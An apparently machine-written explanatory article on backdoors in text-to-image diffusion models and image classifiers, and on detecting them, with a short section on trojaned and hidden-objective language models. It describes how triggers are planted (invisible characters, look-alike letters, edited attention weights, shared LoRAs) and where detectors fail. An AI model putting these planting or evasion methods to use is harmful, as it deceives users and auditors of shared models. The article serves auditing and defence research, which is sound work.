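# Finding implanted associations in diffusion models, and what this teaches about auditing language models

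## Diffusion models, cross-attention and implanted associations

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes that noise in small steps, each guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion is the usual example in research because anyone can download its weights, change them and share the result. This also means that somebody can train a hidden association into a copy, so that one odd character in the prompt produces a picture unrelated to the other words, and then upload the copy as if it were the original. Researchers plant such associations too, to test whether interpretability tools (methods for working out what goes on inside a trained network) can find them. The results bear on the harder job of auditing language models for behaviour that somebody has hidden.

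### From noise to picture

Training begins by damaging real images. Take an image x₀ and mix it with random Gaussian noise ε. Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, a review of 81 studies, give the mixture after t noising steps as

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ measures how much of the original signal survives. It falls from nearly 1 at the start to nearly 0 at the end, when only noise remains. Suppose ᾱₜ is 0.25, a pixel has the value 0.8, and the noise drawn for that pixel is −1. The damaged pixel is then 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.87 × 1, or about −0.47. The network receives the whole damaged image and the step number t, and has to output the noise, which for this pixel means −1. The training loss is the squared distance between the true noise and the predicted noise, averaged over many images, steps and noise draws.

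Predicting the noise is useful because subtracting it and rescaling recovers the original picture: (−0.47 + 0.87) / 0.5 = 0.8.

To make a new image, the sampler (the program that runs the network) begins with pure noise and works backwards. At each step it takes the network's noise estimate ε̂, subtracts part of it, and adds back a little fresh noise η:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t)) + σₜη

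Here αₜ is the signal kept in the single step t, ᾱₜ is the product of all those values up to t, and σₜ sets the size of the fresh noise. Sampling removes the noise gradually because an estimate made from near-pure noise is vague, and later estimates, made from a partly formed picture, are better. The number of steps varies; Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 50 in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Each step leaves an intermediate state that an auditor can inspect.

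Stable Diffusion adds and removes noise on a compressed version of the image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind it, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, which pairs an encoder that shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers with a decoder that expands the grid again. They tried several shrinking factors, and with a factor of eight, a 512-by-512 image becomes a 64-by-64 grid. After denoising, one pass through the decoder produces the visible image.

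Stable Diffusion v1, v2 and SDXL use a U-Net to predict the noise. A U-Net lowers the resolution of its input in stages and then raises it again, with shortcut connections that carry fine detail from the first half of the network to the second.

### How the prompt gets in

A second network, the text encoder, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a marker at the beginning and another at the end, and outputs one vector (a list of numbers) per token. The early Stable Diffusion models use the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vector for a word also reflects its neighbours, and the vector at the end marker roughly summarises the whole prompt. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the encoder's size as 123 million parameters, compared with about 860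 million for the U-Net.

The text vectors enter the U-Net through cross-attention layers. Each layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The queries Q come from the image, one for each location on the grid. The keys K and values V come from the text, one of each per token. The layer computes all three by multiplying its inputs by learned projection matrices. The dot product of a location's query and a token's key gives a score for how relevant that token is there. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key, stops the scores from growing with d. Softmax then turns each location's scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

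For the prompt "boat on lake", the scores at one location where a hull is taking shape might be 2, 0 and 0 for the three words, ignoring the two markers. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which add up to 9.39, so the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. At this location, the layer passes on 0.79 times the value vector of "boat" plus 0.11 times each of the other two. Repeating the calculation at every location and arranging the weights on "boat" in a grid gives the cross-attention map for "boat", which tends to have its highest values where the boat is. A six-word prompt has eight tokens with its markers, and Wang and colleagues collected 51 sets of maps per image, so a single image yields 408 maps.

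Since the weights must add up to 1, one token can gain only if others lose. If a fourth token with a score of 4 is added to the example, it takes 0.85 of the weight, and "boat" drops from 0.79 to 0.12. A planted trigger that dominates the image could plausibly shift the weights in this way, which is the basic reason for looking for triggers in attention maps. But a trigger may not show up there. The map records the weights but not the value vectors, so a change to the values alone would alter the picture without altering the map in that layer. And if the text encoder has already mixed the trigger's influence into every token's vector, the trigger's own map may look ordinary.

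One more piece of machinery affects how strongly the prompt acts. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed blanking out the prompt at random during training, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each sampling step the sampler then runs the network both ways and combines the answers:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(xₜ, c) − w · ε̂(xₜ, ∅)

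where c is the encoded prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt and w is the guidance strength. The same formula is easier to read with s = 1 + w, as ε̂(∅) + s · (ε̂(c) − ε̂(∅)): start from the prediction for no prompt at all, then move s times as far as the prompt alone would have moved it. If one number in the prediction is 0.3 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, then w = 2 gives 0.9. Stronger guidance makes individual images better and the set of images less varied. It also magnifies implants. A trigger in the prompt contributes to the prediction for c and contributes nothing to the prediction for ∅, so whatever difference the trigger makes, the sampler multiplies by s along with everything else.

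### Newer models share one attention operation

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design of Stable Diffusion 3, which replaces the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network that underlies language models. The model cuts the image grid into two-by-two patches, treats each patch as a token, and joins the image and text tokens into one sequence for attention. Image and text tokens have separate weights, but information flows both ways between them. According to *TIDE* (2026), FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image also run on diffusion transformers, and most current state-of-the-art models use this joint design.

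In joint attention, an image location divides its attention among words and other image patches. In the earlier hull example, the word scores were 2, 0 and 0. Adding four image patches that each score 1 lowers the weight on "boat" from 0.79 to 0.36, and the three words together get only 0.46. *Seg4Diff* (2025) splits joint attention into four parts (image-to-image, image-to-text, text-to-image and text-to-text). A researcher can still extract the image-to-text part, but its weights no longer add up to 1 at each location, so a threshold tuned on a U-Net may not transfer.

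In a U-Net model, every cross-attention layer reads the same text-encoder output at every step, so an auditor can monitor that single output. In the joint design, the text vectors change from block to block, as *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) describes, and the image influences them as it forms.

Interpretability research lags behind this shift. When Lakhani and colleagues searched the literature in March 2025, the vast majority of the models studied were still U-Nets. The five implants below were also built on older, U-Net-based Stable Diffusion models, so a good result on them is mainly evidence about that architecture.

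### Planting an association

An implanted association is a link between an input feature and an output that someone deliberately trained or edited into a model. The input feature is the trigger and the output is the target. If the link stays inactive until its trigger appears, researchers call it a backdoor or a trojan. The idea is older than diffusion models. In image classifiers, a small patch on a photograph can force a chosen label. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) gives an example in which the trigger is a Cyrillic "о" and the target is an image of the singer Rick Astley. When the Cyrillic letter replaces a Latin "o" in a prompt for boats on a lake, the model draws Astley.

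*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) describes two requirements for a backdoor. The first is utility, meaning that the model should perform as well as a clean one when the trigger is absent. The second is specificity, meaning that it should reliably produce the target when the trigger is present. Utility makes auditing hard, because a quality check on ordinary prompts will find nothing wrong.

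Five implants recur in detection experiments. They differ in what triggers them and in which part of the model carries them. The descriptions below follow the order in which a prompt passes through the model.

The Rickrolling implant sits entirely in the text encoder. Its trigger is a single character, typically an emoji or a look-alike letter from another alphabet. The U-Net is unmodified and works normally, but when the prompt contains the trigger, it receives text vectors that describe the wrong picture.

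IBA also sits in the text encoder, but its trigger is a sentence structure. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a clean prompt, "The child drew on big paper at table", and a triggered one, "The child at table drew on big paper". Both prompts contain the same words, so searching for a suspicious word cannot reveal the trigger.

*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind the attention analysis) places the implant in the U-Net's cross-attention layers. It edits the projection matrices that produce the keys and values, changing 2.2% of the model's parameters, so that a phrase such as "beautiful cat" acts as a trigger. "Beautiful" and "cat" keep their normal meanings when they appear apart.

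*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) presents BadT2I, whose main trigger is a zero-width space, a character that the text encoder registers but a human reader cannot see. Zhai and colleagues locate the implant in the diffusion process and write their training objective for the U-Net, while the attention-analysis paper by Wang and colleagues lists the component as "full parameter". The descriptions are probably compatible, if "full parameter" means all of the U-Net's weights, but the answer key is slightly less clear for BadT2I than for the others.

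VillanDiffusion also leaves the text encoder unchanged. Its text-to-image version reacts to a word in the prompt, such as "anonymous", and the association is stored in a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that users add to a model to adapt it. People share LoRAs separately from the models they modify, so the base model can be clean.

Zhai and colleagues also plotted the attention map of their invisible trigger for the prompt "A dog runs across the field". When the target was a patch in the corner of the image, the trigger's attention fell on the patch. When the target was a cat in place of the dog, it fell on the cat's nose, whiskers and ears, and when the target was a style, it spread over the whole image. These results are encouraging for using attention maps to find implants, but they come from only a few images, and Zhai and colleagues already knew which token to look at.

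### Why plant something in order to find it

Interpretability tools are hard to grade because usually nobody knows the true answer. If a tool points to a certain layer as the place where a model handles artistic style, a researcher can judge whether that sounds reasonable but usually can't check it. Someone who plants an association knows the trigger, the target and, apart from a small ambiguity in BadT2I, the component it was planted in. They normally also still have the original model for comparison. Researchers can therefore use planted associations to count how often a tool is right.

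A detector that flags every prompt catches every trigger, so a fair test also needs clean prompts. A common summary measure is AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a detector ranks a random triggered input above a random clean one, where 50% is guessing. A subtler problem is that an experimenter who knows the answer can give the tool part of it, for instance by supplying the trigger or by tuning a threshold on the same kind of implant. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what information the tool was given.

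An implanted association is artificial and usually has one trigger and one sharply defined target. A hidden objective in a language model is an undisclosed goal that shapes the model's behaviour across many situations, and it may have no single trigger or sharply defined target.

### Five questions for an audit

The question of whether a tool can find the implant covers several narrower ones, and a tool can do well on one but be useless for another. Separating five of them makes the experiments easier to compare.

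1. Does this input set off an implant? The auditor has a prompt and wants a yes or a no. For a Rickrolling model, the boat prompt with the Cyrillic letter is a yes, and the same prompt in plain Latin letters is a no.

2. Which words are the trigger? Now the auditor has a prompt that is already under suspicion and wants to locate the cause within it. Rickrolling has a clean answer, a single character. With EvilEdit, naming only "cat" would be half right, and with IBA there is no word to name.

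3. Does the model carry this named concept? The auditor arrives with a name, say Rick Astley, and wants to know whether the model can still draw him. A yes is not suspicious in itself, since a clean model may well be able to. The question matters most when somebody claims to have removed the concept.

4. What did someone implant, when the auditor has no trigger, target or concept to start from? This is blind discovery, and it is closest to the position of a person who has just downloaded a stranger's model. Trying prompts one by one does not get far. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word phrases, each of which would need at least one picture, and that search would still miss an invisible character or a sentence structure.

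5. Which components carry it? For Rickrolling the right answer is the text encoder, and for VillanDiffusion it is the add-on. This question generally calls for white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. An auditor with black-box access, who can only send prompts and look at pictures, can attempt the other four.

Finding one of these answers does not necessarily provide the others. A detector can correctly flag the boat prompt without showing the auditor that a single letter is the trigger. Someone can remove the Rickrolling implant by replacing the text encoder with a clean copy, without learning what the implant did.

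## Image classifiers with planted trojans

An image classifier is easier to start with than a diffusion model. It gives a picture a score for each label on a fixed list, so a trojan is a visual feature that forces a wrong label. Security researchers first built such trojans to study attacks and worried most about triggers that people cannot see. Entrants in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), for example, had to detect and reconstruct trojans made to be hard to detect.

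Researchers can also use trojans to test explanation methods. Many of these methods highlight part of a photograph as the reason for its label. When a trojan causes the label, the true reason is the trigger, so researchers can check whether a method highlights it. Lin, Lee and Celik (2021), in *What Do You See?*, trained 36 classifiers with triggers that varied in colour, shape, texture, location and size, and ran seven explanation methods on them. Six of the seven failed to highlight the whole trigger.

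### Twelve trojans in one network

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a benchmark. They planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They chose triggers that the public would recognise because they wanted to test tools that help people inspect a network.

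Casper and colleagues planted the trojans by altering a small share of the training data and training the network on it for two more passes. For a patch trojan, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley emoji, at a random spot in one of every 3,000 images and changed the label. For a style trojan, they repainted one image in 3,000 in a texture such as elephant skin. For a natural-feature trojan, they changed only the labels of about one image in 1,500, for example relabelling photographs that already contained a fork as cicadas. They think this last type may be the most realistic, since any ImageNet network learns to link forks with food in much the same way. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

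The table lists the trojans. Four of them work only on pictures of one class, which is given in brackets. The last column comes from the survey described below.

| Trigger | Type | Forced label | How often the trigger works | People who identified it, using all nine tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Bullfrog | 95.8% | 70% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Albatross | 93.3% | 73% |
| Green star | Patch | Orangutan (wallets) | 98.0% | 55% |
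| Strawberry | Patch | Goose (red wolves) | 92.0% | 35% |
| Jaguar | Style | Vizsla | 98.1% | 12% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Ice cream | 100% | 4% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Ruler (piggy banks) | 96.0% | 7% |
| Wood grain | Style | Capuchin (ladles) | 82.0% | 7% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Cicada | 30.8% | 88% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Bucket | 38.7% | 94% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Cellphone | 37.2% | 96% |
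| Donut | Natural feature | Spoonbill | 42.8% | 45% |

### Highlighting a trigger that is already in the picture

Attribution tools, also called saliency tools, mark the pixels that mattered most for a picture's label. Casper and colleagues ran sixteen of them on 100 images with a patch trigger, using the ResNet-50 and a second network, VGG-19. They scored each tool by the pixelwise correlation between its map and a mask with ones where the patch was and zeros elsewhere. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which traces outlines in the picture without using the network.

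Only five of the sixteen tools beat the edge detector on average, and by modest margins. Occlusion was the only one to beat it consistently. It runs a small experiment on the network, covering one region of the picture at a time and recording how far the label's score falls.

This is a poor result, given that the tools were tested on images containing the trigger, but the scoring is strict. A map that highlighted only the smiley's eyes would correlate weakly with the mask, but it would still help a person find the emoji immediately.

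### Drawing the trigger from scratch

An auditor rarely has a picture that contains the trigger, so feature-synthesis tools are designed to generate one. The simplest version starts from random pixels, computes how the "bullfrog" score would change with each pixel, nudges all of them in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. If the network has a trojan that makes it label pictures containing a smiley as bullfrogs, something like a smiley may appear. But pictures of bullfrogs also raise the score, so the image may show bullfrog features instead.

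Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two new ones, which differ mainly in how they restrict the search. TABOR, for example, penalises large patterns. Robust feature-level adversaries adjust the inner activations of an image generator so that the results look more like objects than noise. SNAFUE, one of the new tools, makes synthetic patches in the same way and searches a library of 265,457 natural images for those that the classifier represents most similarly to the patches.

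Every tool had full access to the network and received the target label, plus the source class for trojans that needed one. No tool had to identify which of the 1,000 labels were trojan targets, so the test does not cover blind discovery, the fourth of the five audit questions.

To score the results, Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one tool, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, people chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The group that saw images from all nine tools chose correctly 49% of the time, averaged over the twelve trojans. The group that saw images from the best single tool, a version of robust feature-level adversaries, chose correctly 47% of the time, and the difference is not statistically significant.

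So 49% is the share of multiple-choice questions that people answered correctly, not the share of trojans they discovered. If people guessed at random whenever they failed to recognise a trigger, they recognised it about 42% of the time. The figure also doesn't measure false alarms, because the tools ran only on labels that had an implant and every question had a right answer.

Success rates varied widely around the average. With all nine tools, people identified natural-feature triggers 81% of the time and patches 58%, but styles only about 8%, which is worse than guessing. The images for style trojans seem to have led people to wrong options. Results for individual tools also varied by trigger. With one version of robust feature-level adversaries, 98% of people recognised the fork and 10% the strawberry, while the other version's figures were 1% and 69%. An auditor who doesn't know the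 trigger can't tell in advance which version to trust, so it makes sense to run several.

Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the crowdworkers with CLIP, the image-and-text model described earlier. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was at most 21% for every tool.

### The 2024 competition

The benchmark then became a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Entrants had to beat the 49% with a new method, and new groups of 100 people answered the same questions about the entrants' images or captions.

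Only one entry, the method of Yun and colleagues, is labelled a new record on the organisers' results page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. The second-place entry, FEUD, synthesised a trigger, captioned it, and used a diffusion model to redraw it more realistically. Its scores average about 45%, so it and the entries ranked below it did worse than the old baseline. This comparison is slightly unfair to the entries, because the baseline pooled nine tools and each entry was a single method, but 45% is also below the score of the best single tool of 2023.

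A second challenge had more encouraging results. The organisers planted four more natural-feature trojans and kept their triggers secret. They gave entrants the target labels (lawn mower, drum, coho salmon and punching bag) and allowed one guess for each trigger, using any method. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Five teams made 20 guesses, and 15 were right. These teams did not have eight options to choose from, as the survey participants did, so this is better evidence of discovery, although the results also depend on each team's judgement as well as its tool.

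Two teams found all four trojans. Yun and colleagues trained an image generator to produce patches that push the network towards the target label, penalizing patches that look like the target itself. They also looked for labels that the trojaned network confused but a benign network did not. The other team used *TextCAVs* (2024), which trains a linear map from CLIP's representations to the classifier's internal activations. The map turns a word such as "carrot" into a direction inside the classifier, and the method measures how much a small step in that direction would raise the score for "drum". The team repeated this for a long list of words in both the trojaned network and an ordinary ImageNet network, then ranked the words by how much their influence differed between the two.

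Both teams compared the suspect network with a clean one. Two teams are too few to prove that the comparison made the difference, but the wrong guesses suggest why it would help. One team guessed "barrel" for the drum and "boxing gloves" for the punching bag. Any classifier might associate these things with those labels, and subtracting a clean network's associations should remove many such associations.

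None of the four methods in the survey worked on style trojans. In their report on the competition, Casper and colleagues say the triggers themselves may be too hard for crowdworkers to interpret.

### Six years of TrojAI

TrojAI, a research programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began work in 2020. Its teams mostly had a different task, which was to estimate how likely a trained model was to contain a trojan. The test sets included both clean and trojaned models, so this work did measure false alarms. The AUC figures here are for ranking whole models, not single inputs.

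*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches. The first is weight analysis, which needs no inputs. A program computes statistics of a model's weights, such as their averages, extremes and eigenvalues, and a classifier trained on models labelled clean or trojaned checks these statistics for patterns that suggest a trojan. One team's version scored an AUC between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of seven rounds, but 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 on one of the malware rounds. The method works best on small models and gets worse as they grow, probably because a large network has so many spare parameters that a trojan can be spread thinly across them. It also needs similar models already known to be clean or trojaned, which somebody who downloads a single unfamiliar model may not have.

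Trigger inversion, the other approach, resembles feature synthesis, except that a program replaces the crowdworkers. For each possible label, the program searches for a small change that makes the classifier assign that label to other inputs. A planted trigger is usually a shortcut, so a label that needs an unusually small change is suspicious. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the programme. Results depended heavily on the implementation. In the image-classification round of February 2021, three teams' inversion methods scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

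Inversion is slow, and it relies on the trigger being small and consistent. One object-detection round allowed ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners would have needed 50 hours on average. Stopping the search early can miss the true target label. In one TrojAI model, the pattern for that label was larger than the patterns for many innocent labels until the fifth round of optimisation.

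In a 2024 round, four teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.00 on language models whose trojans had fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem for which traditional detection is computationally infeasible. They are referring to triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which no search over short phrases would cover.

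The programme also looked for trojans inside language models. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, on a question-answering model with the trigger word "playfully". They could not tie any feature to the trojan, because a harmless control word, "talkative", shifted the features in a similar way. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, did far better on other trojaned language models. The best layer's probe separated active from inactive trojans with an average AUC of 0.935. But the probes were trained on labelled examples of each trigger at work, so they only confirmed trojans that were already known.

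### Is a trojan a fair test?

The case for the benchmark is that the right answer is known and that ordinary test data will not reveal a trojan, just as it will not reveal many real faults. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* accepts that real bugs are often unlike trojans and describes the benchmark as a "basic sanity check".

Casper and colleagues also worry that trojans may be much easier to find than real faults, because training tends to make the link between trigger and response unusually strong. They doubt, too, that failing the benchmark is strong evidence against a tool. But if trojans are easy to find, success proves little and failure should count for more, at least for a tool meant to find such links.

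For the claim about strength, they cite Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, who define it precisely. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when k training examples contain that feature. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the result. A few extra photographs of a rare dog breed help the model a lot with that breed, while a few extra photographs with grass in them hardly matter. Khaddaj and colleagues then assume that a backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Their reason is that any stronger feature would itself make a better backdoor, and a defender should want to find that one first. It is a sensible working assumption, and a detector they built on it worked against a range of standard attacks, but it doesn't establish that every implant is unusually strong.

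The twelve trojans suggest that stronger implants are not necessarily easier to find. Patch triggers worked 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 31% to 43% for natural-feature triggers, even though the patches were implanted with half as many altered images. People still identified the natural features more often. Four of five teams found the weakest implant, the secret chair trojan, which worked 17.6% of the time, while almost nobody recognised the elephant-skin style, which worked every time. In this benchmark, whether a tool could draw the trigger and a person could name it probably mattered more than the trojan's strength. The comparison isn't clean, because the survey offered written options for natural features and pictures for the rest.

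TrojAI tested weak implants more directly, with mixed results. In a question-answering round, Reese and colleagues reran the detectors on models whose triggers worked much less reliably than in the official test, and the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. They then tested the four best detectors from the 2024 language-model round, all with perfect scores, on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case it was roughly no better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, but it shows that a perfect score on strong implants does not guarantee a good score on weaker ones.

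Trigger-like weaknesses also arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) presents evidence that most kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts in clean models. These natural triggers caused false alarms throughout TrojAI. One team's remedy, Ex-Ray, checks whether a suspected trigger changes the same internal features that already distinguish the two classes, and if so treats it as natural. This improved the accuracy of several scanners, but Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can separate planted from natural triggers without some assumption about the data or the attack. To illustrate this, they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The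 resulting classifier was more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared, as it might have been if the cats in the original photographs had worn hats.

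## T2IShield: reading a planted trigger from cross-attention maps

TrojAI's teams mostly scored whole models. Auditors can also inspect the cross-attention maps that a text-to-image model produces each time it runs. T2IShield, a detector from 2024, uses those maps to decide whether a prompt contains a trigger, then searches the prompt for the word responsible. The idea grew out of earlier work that used the maps to edit and explain ordinary pictures.

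### What a map can explain

*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) showed that cross-attention maps help determine a picture's layout. Using Google's Imagen model, Hertz and colleagues generated a picture of a lemon cake and saved its maps. They then changed the prompt to name another kind of cake, started from the same noise, and replaced the new maps with the saved ones while keeping the new prompt's value vectors. The new cake kept the old composition, whereas without the saved maps the same noise led to a picture with a completely different structure. When they changed "bicycle" to "car" and replaced the maps at every denoising step, the model still drew a bicycle.

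*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined the maps into one heat map per word. Each cross-attention layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and the layers work at different resolutions, so a single word has many maps at every step. DAAM enlarges them to the size of the picture and adds them over heads, layers and steps. It then makes a yes-or-no mask by keeping the pixels whose value is at least some fraction of the highest value, and 0.4 worked best. Tang and colleagues had also tried altering the input slightly and watching the output, much as occlusion does for classifiers, but even minor changes gave a significantly different image.

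The DAAM paper checked its heat maps against hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 200 generated pictures, 100 from ordinary captions and 100 from captions with the nouns swapped at random. The score was intersection over union, which is the area shared by the outline and the mask made from the heat map, divided by the total area they cover together. If a mask covers 60 pixels, the object covers 50 and they share 40, the score is 40/70, or 57%. On 80 common object types, DAAM averaged 64.8% for the ordinary captions and 60.8% for the scrambled ones. For the ordinary captions, a mask over the whole picture scored 20.4%, and Mask2Former, a network trained on labelled outlines, scored 84.0%.

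Nobody can outline "running" or "quickly" in an image, so Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the maps for other parts of speech. Raters scored the maps for adjectives, verbs and nouns close to "good", and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". Tang and colleagues describe these ratings only as evidence of plausibility. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) refines the method by favouring the heads that respond most to a given concept over an average of all heads. But DAAM remains a standard baseline, for example in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026).

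The cross-attention map for "monkey" usually highlights the monkey, but this doesn't show that the word caused the monkey to appear there. *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models* (Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues, 2024) includes a picture generated from the prompt "monkey with hat walking". The map for "mouth", a word that was not in the prompt, highlighted the monkey's mouth. A high value in the map means that an image location matches a word's key, and a word can match a location without having influenced it.

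A word's vector can also contain another word's meaning. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) encoded a full prompt, kept the vectors of one word or phrase, replaced all the others with padding, and looked at what the model drew. The vector for "pool" produced a pool table when the prompt was "a pool by a table" and a swimming pool when it was "a pool by a chair". In their main experiments, on a FLUX model, they found such leakage in about 11% of 15,950 pairs of words or phrases. The map for "pool" would show where the pool table is, but an auditor could easily miss that "table" had changed what was drawn there.

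The maps carry traces of neighbouring words. In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to guess which of ten colours appeared in prompts such as "a red car" from the map for "car" alone. Accuracy averages about 43% on the five colours they list, compared with 10% for random guessing. Classifiers given the map for "a" did no better than chance, presumably because CLIP's text encoder passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and "a" comes before the colour.

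This leakage makes the maps less reliable as explanations, but it is useful for detection. A trigger that affects the vectors of other words in the prompt may also change their maps.

### When the other words copy the trigger

In *T2IShield* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who later developed Dynamic Attention Analysis, found that a planted trigger changes the cross-attention maps of the other words in a prompt. In a clean prompt, each word's map has its own pattern, related to the word's meaning. When a trigger is present, the other words' maps take on the structure of the trigger's map. They call this the assimilation phenomenon, and their explanation is that a trigger has to suppress the other words to force its own picture.

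The group's follow-up paper, *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes how this could happen inside a text encoder. It compares a clean and a backdoored encoder on the prompt "zzzz a man with glasses", where "zzzz" is the trigger. The tokens draw mostly on the marker at the start of the prompt in the clean encoder, but mostly on "zzzz" in the backdoored one. The backdoored encoder's token vectors therefore take in the same content and become alike, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8 (1 means the same direction). Since the U-Net computes its keys from these vectors, similar vectors lead to similar maps. This explains implants like Rickrolling, but it can't fully explain VillanDiffusion, which leaves the text encoder unchanged and still produces some assimilation.

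The explanation also suggests that the method should struggle with triggers that only add an attribute, such as a style, to whatever the prompt asks for. Struppek and colleagues describe this kind of Rickrolling trigger as well as one that replaces the whole picture. With an attribute trigger, the other words in the prompt must still shape the picture, so the trigger is less likely to flatten their maps.

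### Scoring the similarity

T2IShield first averages each token's maps over 50 denoising steps. Its simpler test then measures how far the L averaged maps M⁽ⁱ⁾ lie from their common mean M̄:

F = (1/L) · Σᵢ √( Σₓ,ᵧ (M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄)² )

The inner sum runs over all grid locations. Its square root is the Frobenius norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance applied to a grid of numbers. F is 0 when the maps are identical, so a low score is suspicious. Wang and colleagues flag any prompt that scores below 2.5.

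This example uses the prompt "boat on lake" and maps with only four locations, listed in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. The numbers are invented, and any remaining attention goes to the markers.

| Case | "boat" | "on" | "lake" | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Triggered | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0 | 0.13 |
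| Triggered, uneven strength | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 |

In the clean case the mean map is 0.3 everywhere. The map for "boat" differs from it by 0.3 at each of the four locations, a distance of √(4 × 0.09) = 0.6. The map for "lake" is also 0.6 away and the map for "on" is 0 away, so F = (0.6 + 0 + 0.6)/3 = 0.4. In the second row, the three maps share a pattern and differ only slightly in strength. The distances are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and F falls to 0.13. (Real maps have many more locations, so these scores are not comparable with the threshold of 2.5.)

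The third row shows the weakness of the test. All three maps have the same flat pattern, but their strengths differ so much that F is back at 0.4, and the test can't distinguish this prompt from the clean one. VillanDiffusion's maps are somewhat like this. Wang and colleagues note that its triggers make the other maps similar in structure but leave their intensities uneven.

Their second test looks at which locations rise and fall together from word to word. It compresses each map to a list of 20 numbers Sᵢ and computes the covariance matrix

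C = (1/(L − 1)) · Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Sᵢ − S̄)ᵀ

where S̄ is the average list. Without the compression step, the four-location example is easy to check by hand. In the clean case, "boat" is above average at the top left and below average at the bottom left, and "lake" is the reverse. The covariance of those two locations is (−0.09 + 0 − 0.09)/2 = −0.09. In the third row, a word that is strong in one place is strong everywhere, so the covariance is (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.07. The sign gives away a difference that F misses.

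T2IShield then takes the logarithm of the covariance matrix, a standard step that makes straight-line geometry usable on such matrices. It passes the result to linear discriminant analysis, a simple classifier that learns from labelled clean and triggered prompts the single direction that best separates the two groups.

### Halving the prompt

Once a test has flagged a prompt, T2IShield looks for the trigger by cutting the prompt in half. It generates a picture from the first half and compares it with the picture from the full prompt. If the two pictures are similar enough, the trigger is probably in the first half, and the search continues there. Otherwise it tries the second half. If neither half produces a similar enough picture, it treats the flag as a false alarm.

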